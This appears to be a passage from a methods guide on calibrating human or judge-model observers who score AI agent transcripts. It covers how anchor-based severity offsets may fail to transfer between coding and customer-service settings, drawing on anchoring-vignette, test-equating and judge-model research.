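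A averaged 4.2 on the anchors, which puts B's severity at 1.0. Conduct in coding and B's extra severity must therefore add up to 4.5. B's scores would be the same whether conduct were 4.5 with no extra severity or 4.0 with extra severity of 0.5. Scoring 2,500 anchors instead of 25 would make the total more precise without showing how to divide it. Adding observers would not help either, because ten observers in ten settings produce only 20 averages, and allowing for extra severity raises the number of unknowns from 20 to 29.

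Anchors are still useful because they allow a weaker assumption. The analyst has to assume only that the difference in severity between A and B is the same on coding transcripts as on the anchors, whereas without anchors the analyst would have to assume that A and B are equally severe.

### Why severity may change

The table gives five possible causes of extra severity. The evaluator would detect only some of them by looking separately at the anchors from coding.

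| Cause | Example | Would coding anchors reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different range of conduct | B is harsher than A only on serious misconduct, which is more common in coding than in the anchors | Yes, if they cover the same range |
| Inside knowledge | B knows that the files an agent deleted had no backup | Only if they come from a project B knows |
| Local norms | B no longer minds coding agents installing software without asking | Usually |
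| Information outside the transcript | B can look up the history of each coding task | Only if B can do the same for the anchors |
| Extra care with anchors | B recognises some anchors, reads them twice and finds more faults | No |

Local norms are a problem only if they are confined to one setting. If months of reading bad sessions have made B more lenient about everything, B also rates the anchors more leniently, so the offset already includes the change.

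An observer with inside knowledge may score differently without being biased. Suppose B scores a deletion 9 because there was no backup, while A, who does not know this, scores it 4. Subtracting the difference would discard a fact about the agent's conduct. It is better to tell A that there was no backup and see how much of the difference remains.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. V-Dem's experts rated their own countries more harshly than outsiders did, but local norms could make an observer more lenient in their own setting.

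### The same requirement in other fields

Survey researchers face this problem when people rate themselves. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on health in India. People in Kerala live the longest and report by far the most illness, while people in Bihar have poor medical care, die younger and report the least. Kerala's residents presumably have a stricter idea of good health.

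King and colleagues address this problem by having people rate themselves and several imaginary characters on the same scale. In one example about political influence, all the characters lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who seems certain to win and has promised to help, whereas Moses cannot vote and suffers in silence. Respondents rate how much say each character has in government, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and the researchers use these answers to correct the respondents' ratings of their own influence.

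The correction needs two assumptions. *Vignette equivalence* means that all respondents see the same level of influence in each story, apart from random error. *Response consistency* means that each respondent uses the answer categories in the same way for the characters as for themselves. Response consistency would fail if people who felt inferior to the characters required more influence to rate themselves as having "a lot of say" than to rate the characters that way. For an AI evaluator, response consistency corresponds to transfer, which means that severity measured on the anchors also holds in the observer's own setting.

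Researchers can test response consistency if they have an objective measure of what people are rating. Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, studied people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. At three sites, some participants also took tests such as a timed four-metre walk and recalling a list of words. If these tests capture how well people move or remember, differences in their self-ratings that the test results don't explain show where they draw the line between, say, mild and moderate difficulty. The researchers then compared these lines with the ones the same people drew for the characters in the vignettes.

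Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, and Hirve and colleagues concluded that the vignettes could not be used to correct these comparisons. The test of response consistency was fairly small, with 293 people for mobility and 373 for cognition. *Slipping anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) also rejected both assumptions for older people in England, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for cognition. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes violations as common.

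These tests may exaggerate the failures. A person with painful knees may walk four metres quickly and still be right to report difficulty, but their report would look like the result of a stricter standard. An AI evaluator who used log data as the objective measure, such as the number of unauthorised commands per session, would have the same problem unless the logs captured everything that ought to affect the score.

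Personal experience may also change how people read the vignettes. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* suggests that people who have had a health problem may rate a character with that problem differently. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* uses vignettes about general matters such as tiredness and pain, citing earlier work that found these less likely to break either assumption than vignettes about particular diseases. Anchors about widely understood tasks may have a similar advantage, but they cannot show how B treats specialised conduct found only in coding.

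Test equating requires *population invariance*, meaning that the formula for converting scores from one test form to another should be the same whichever group of people the analyst uses to calculate it. For A and B, this means that both would find the same gap between the settings if each scored both. If B is 1.0 points harsher than A in both customer service and coding, both find a gap of 0.5. If B is 1.0 points harsher in customer service but 1.5 in coding, B still finds a gap of 0.5 but A finds none.

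Von Davier and Han (2004), in *Population Invariance and Linear Equating for the Non-Equivalent Groups Design NEAT*, checked this requirement by calculating the conversion separately for men and women with three linear methods. Results differed least between the sexes with the Levine method and most with the Tucker method, so the choice of method can affect how badly the requirement fails. An evaluator with several people in each setting could similarly calculate the gap separately for experienced and new observers. Agreement between the two groups is encouraging, but it does not show how A's team would have scored coding.

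Laboratory medicine has an equivalent requirement for reference materials, the samples that laboratories use to check their measurements. A reference material is *commutable* between two methods if their results on it are related in the same way as their results on patients' samples. Manufacturers often freeze-dry reference serum or add preservatives, and this processing can change some methods' results. Suppose two methods agree on patients' blood, but one reads 10 units higher on the reference serum. If a laboratory subtracted 10 units from that method's results, the two methods would no longer agree on patients' blood.

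Anchors that an editor has shortened or made anonymous could fail in the same way. B might be harsher than A on an extract of 20 messages, but no harsher on the original 500. Laboratories test commutability by running patients' samples through both methods alongside the reference material. Similarly, A and B can both score some ordinary transcripts alongside the anchors.

### What the scores leave open

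Equating specialists have worked out how much the data can establish without an assumption about transfer. In *A Critical View on the NEAT Equating Design*, San Martín and González (2022) point out that nobody in the usual design takes both test forms, so half of the information needed to convert scores between the forms is missing. Analysts commonly make up for this by assuming that people with the same anchor score would do equally well on a form, whichever group they belong to. San Martín and González call this assumption "not empirically refutable" because no scores from the design could contradict it.

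San Martín and González then calculate what can be concluded without the assumption. Suppose A flags 20% of 200 customer-service transcripts, and the evaluator wants to know what share of all 400 transcripts A would flag. A flagged 40 of the customer-service transcripts and might have flagged anywhere from none to all of the 200 coding transcripts, so the share is between 40/400 (10%) and 240/400 (60%). The width of this range, 50 percentage points, equals the share of transcripts that A never scored. In a real data set where 1,655 people took one form and 1,638 took the other, San Martín and González's ranges are about as wide. Taking anchor scores into account doesn't solve the problem, because at any given anchor score it can narrow the range for one form only by widening the range for the other.

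On the 0-to-10 scale, A's average for coding could be anywhere from 0 to 10, so the gap could be anywhere from −4 to 6. Most of that range is implausible, but ruling it out requires a judgement about B that cannot be based on the anchors.

Partial assumptions can narrow the range of possible answers without fixing a single one. Stronger assumptions narrow it further but are harder to believe. San Martín and González use a Chilean university entrance exam in science, where students choose a form that emphasises physics, chemistry or biology. They assume that students tend to do better on the form they chose than they would have on another, which narrows the ranges, especially at high scores. An evaluator could similarly assume that B is at least as harsh in coding as on the anchors, in which case the gap is at most 0.5. Assuming instead that B's extra severity in coding is between −0.3 and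 0.3 puts the gap between 0.2 and 0.8, before allowing for sampling error.

Trying several equating methods does not test the assumption. *The Missing Data Assumptions of the Neat Design and their Implications* (Sinharay and Holland, 2010) shows that three standard methods each fill in the missing scores with a different assumption about how the two groups are alike. For A and B, the offset gave a gap of 0.5 and linear equating gave 0.44 on A's scale. This close agreement is not evidence that the relationship between the observers on the anchors also holds in coding, because both methods assume it does.

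### How much judge models' severity has varied

The most favourable evidence comes from essays scored with a single rubric. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges' overall severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores on the Portuguese essays. Differences in their severity across the eight essay topics accounted for only 1.0%.

The second percentage makes the changes look less important than they are. The variances behind the two figures are 4,048 and 245, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A typical offset between two judges is therefore

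√(2 × 4,048) = 90 points

and the typical change in that offset from one topic to another is

√(4 × 245) = 31 points

An adjustment based on one topic would still remove most of a typical offset on another. But 31 points equals 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is more than half the adjusted gap between coding and customer service. Coding and customer service also probably differ from each other more than two essay topics from the same exam do.

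Severity varied much more between the Portuguese and English essays. On the Portuguese essays, Sonnet 4.6 was harsher than Llama 3.3 70B by 219 points, or 22% of the scale. On the English essays, Llama was harsher by an average of 0.7% of the scale. Using the Portuguese essays as anchors for the English ones would have created a large difference between two judges who were almost equally severe on the English essays.

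The English essays came in four sets, each with its own scoring guide, and offsets also varied between sets. Haiku 4.5 was harsher than Sonnet 4.5 by 18.5% of the scale on one set but more lenient by 3.9% on another.

Sunkavalli expressed each judge's severity in standard deviations of the human scores and compared the two collections. The changes in severity from one collection to the other ranged from −0.84 to +0.42, and 5 of the 11 judges changed enough to be flagged. The collections differed in language, rubric, scale, type of essay, students and human markers, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

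In a separate test that changed only the rubric, the 11 judges scored 125 of the Portuguese essays again, giving one overall score instead of five separate ones. Their severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, this range implies that the offset between two typical judges changed by about 96 points, or 1.0 on a 0-to-10 scale, which is as large as the offset between A and B.

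Even rewording the rubric changed the order of severity among judges. About 3 of the 55 possible pairs of judges swapped places with a paraphrased Portuguese rubric, and about 12 did with a paraphrased English one. Sunkavalli treats the comparisons between collections and between rubric structures as exploratory, but the size of the differences is reason enough not to reuse an offset after changing the rubric.

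Severity can also depend on how good the work is. The judges squeezed scores towards the middle, averaging 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 points below on the strongest fifth. This pattern is partly due to errors in the human scores. Some essays are in the bottom fifth only because a human marker was too harsh, and almost any other marker would score them higher. Sunkavalli therefore considers the figures upper limits, although the squeezing on two of the English sets held up in a check that avoided this problem. The risk for transfer is greatest when A is a person and B is a model. If both are models that squeeze their scores by the same amount, the offset between them stays the same.

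The scoring procedure can matter more than the rubric did in Sunkavalli's test. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open-source models rate AI-written treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The models scored each recommendation from 0 to 100, once with a rubric written for that patient and once without. The rubric lowered Nemotron's average score by 22.30 points and Gemma-4's by 45.72.

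The two models' scores fell by different amounts, which changed the offset between them by 23 points, or 2.3 on a 0-to-10 scale. For another pair, the order reversed on some questions. Without the rubric, Gemma-4 gave scores 11.5 to 14.7 points higher than Qwen-3.5's, depending on the question. With the rubric, Gemma-4's scores ranged from 7.1 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Baek and colleagues conclude that a rater's identity does not provide a "uniform, transferable correction across protocols".

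The two procedures also differed in format. With the rubric, models rated each required element 0, 1 or 2 and the total determined the score, whereas without it they chose a single number. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the rubric's content from the effect of the format. It also compared the procedures on the same recommendations, so it is not evidence that severity changes between settings when the procedure stays the same.

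These results suggest planning for about 0.3 points of extra severity when observers use the same procedure on similar material, and 1.0 or more when the rubric or format differs. Both figures come from essays and medical advice. Extra severity could be larger on agent transcripts, because settings differ in many ways at once.

### Testing for transfer

#### Comparing home and foreign anchors

The cheapest test is to take anchors from every setting and calculate the offset separately for each source. An anchor from coding is a home anchor for B and a foreign one for A. Suppose the set has 30 anchors from each setting, and B is 1.4 points harsher than A on the coding anchors but only 0.6 harsher on the customer-service ones. The average offset is still 1.0, but A and B would give different answers about the AI system:

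- On A's scale, coding scores 5.5 − 1.4 = 4.1 and customer service 4.0, a gap of 0.1.
- On B's scale, coding scores 5.5 and customer service 4.0 + 0.6 = 4.6, a gap of 0.9.

The adjusted gap of 0.5 is halfway between the two gaps. If the evaluator wants to know how A would score coding, they should calculate the offset from the coding anchors alone. If neither observer is a better reference, the evaluator should report both gaps.

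The standard error of the difference between the two offsets is

1.5 × √(1/30 + 1/30) = 0.39

The observed difference of 0.8 is just over two standard errors, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. The table shows how large a difference must be for the test to detect it at least 80% of the time.

| Anchors from each setting | Standard error | Smallest difference usually detected |
|---|---|---|
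| 12 or 13, as in the original set of 25 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 140 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

With 30 anchors from each setting, the test would miss a true difference of 0.5 about three times in four. A statistically nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence of transfer. The evaluator should report the range of differences that the test leaves plausible.

If all ten observers on a panel are 0.5 points harsher in their own settings than on the anchors, every setting's average rises by the same amount and the settings can still be compared. The comparison is distorted only when observers change by different amounts. Lin and Lee describe a suitable kind of model in *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national (in)comparability of survey measures*. About 2,000 people in each of nine European countries placed three imaginary parties on a left-right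 scale, and the model divides the variation in these placements into parts for the party, the country, and the combination of the two.

Lin and Lee found relatively little variation between Western European countries in how people used the scale. Their measure adds the part for the country to the part for the combination. An evaluator should keep these parts separate, because the offset removes a general difference between observers but not differences that depend on where a transcript came from.

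#### Exchanging ordinary transcripts

A has to score some of B's ordinary transcripts, because home anchors cannot show whether B takes more care with anchors or how information the anchors leave out affects B's scores. The evaluator should draw these transcripts at random after B has scored them, so that B could not have treated them differently. A should receive everything B had, including any task history.

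With 30 exchanged coding transcripts, the offset in coding has a standard error of 1.5/√30 = 0.27. The difference between this offset and the one from 25 anchors has a standard error of 0.41, so the exchange is no more sensitive as a test of transfer than 30 home anchors per setting. But it also gives a direct estimate of B's severity in coding, slightly more precise than the one from the 25 anchors, so the evaluator should use the exchanged transcripts for the adjustment and the anchors as a check on it.

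If A is not allowed to see B's material, a bridge observer with access to both settings can score samples from each instead.

#### Changing the context

Another test is to show B the same transcript with and without its local context, such as the project's documentation and earlier tasks. This is easy with a judge model, which can score both versions in separate sessions. If the changes in its scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, 30 transcripts give a standard error of 0.18, enough to detect an average change of 0.5 about 80% of the time. The test is more sensitive than a comparison with A because it leaves out disagreements between A and B about individual transcripts.

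If context raises B's scores by 0.5, A should take the same test where possible. If A's scores also rise by 0.5, the context contains information about the agent's conduct that both observers should have. If only B's scores rise, B's severity depends on the context, and anchors without that context understate how harsh B is in ordinary work.

People may remember their first score, so human observers should see only one version of each transcript. With 60 transcripts divided at random between the two versions, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is 2.0 × √(2/30) = 0.52, so only large effects would be detectable.

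*The validity of anchoring vignettes*, a student thesis, describes a test for human raters. Forty-eight students rated their own sleep, drinking and mood and answered detailed questions about them. The researcher used the answers to write a "replica" of each student, an imaginary person with the same problems, so that ratings of the two could be compared. Similarly, an evaluator could change the names and products in some of B's old transcripts so that they seem to come from another company, then have B score them again some months later. If B is more lenient on the disguised versions, knowing that a transcript comes from B's own company makes B harsher. The comparison also needs some undisguised repeats, since B's severity may have drifted in the meantime.

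Human observers who spend longer on anchors than on ordinary transcripts may be taking extra care with them. If B takes 40 minutes over an anchor and 20 over an ordinary transcript of the same length, B's scores on the anchors probably don't represent B's usual standard.

### Finding the tipping point

When tests cannot rule out extra severity, the evaluator can calculate how much of it would change the conclusion. For A and B,

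gap = raw gap − offset − extra severity = 1.5 − 1.0 − extra severity

| B's extra severity in coding | Coding average on A's scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The *tipping point* is 0.5. If B is half a point harsher in coding than on the anchors, the gap between the two settings disappears, and if B is harsher still, customer service becomes the worse setting. B would reach the tipping point by scoring half of the coding transcripts one point more harshly than the anchors suggest, or one in ten of them five points more harshly. Someone who knows B's work can judge whether either pattern is plausible more easily than they can judge an average of half a point.

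Evidence from judge models makes an extra severity of 0.5 quite plausible. That is less than twice the typical change in severity between essay topics under one rubric, and about half the typical change when the rubric's structure changed.

It would take more extra severity to erase a larger gap. If B's average for coding were 7.5 instead of 5.5, the adjusted gap would be 2.5, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 3.2. Extra severity would have to reach 1.8 before the interval included zero, and 2.5 before the gap disappeared.

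The evaluator can also include uncertainty about transfer in the interval. If extra severity is as likely to be positive as negative and has a typical size of 0.3, the standard error of the adjusted gap rises from 0.36 to

√(0.36² + 0.3²) = 0.47

The interval widens from between −0.2 and 1.2 to between −0.4 and 1.4. With a typical size of 1.0, it runs from −1.6 to 2.6, which makes the comparison almost useless. The typical size is a judgement, so the evaluator should state it and explain where it came from.

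### Applying, widening or withholding the adjustment

The evaluator can apply the adjustment without widening the interval when two conditions hold. First, observers must have scored the anchors and their ordinary transcripts with the same rubric, prompt, score format and access to information. Second, a test using home anchors or an exchange must have ruled out extra severity large enough to change the conclusion. The tipping point determines how precise this test must be. If a test with 30 anchors from each setting finds no difference, the true difference is unlikely to exceed about 0.8. That may be precise enough for a gap of 2.5, but it is far from enough for a gap of 0.5.

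If the scoring conditions match but the test is missing or too imprecise, the evaluator should widen the interval and publish the tipping point with it.

The evaluator should withhold the adjusted comparison in any of these cases:

- The rubric or score format differed between the anchors and the ordinary transcripts.
- An observer routinely relied on information that the anchors lacked, such as an AI system's hidden reasoning.
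- The anchors contained nothing like the conduct that dominates one of the settings.
- Home and foreign anchors gave offsets so different that the observers disagree about which setting is worse.

Until an exchange is possible, the evaluator should report each setting on its own observer's scale, as with observers who share no transcripts. The evaluator should not use the raw gap as a substitute.

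A and B used the same procedure throughout, but their 25 anchors include only 12 or 13 from each setting, too few to detect extra severity of 0.5. The evaluator should therefore report the gap as 0.5 with an interval of at least −0.4 to 1.4, and should not rank the two settings. If a decision depends on the ranking, A could score 100 of B's coding transcripts. That would measure B's severity in coding with a standard error of 0.15, without assuming anything about the anchors.
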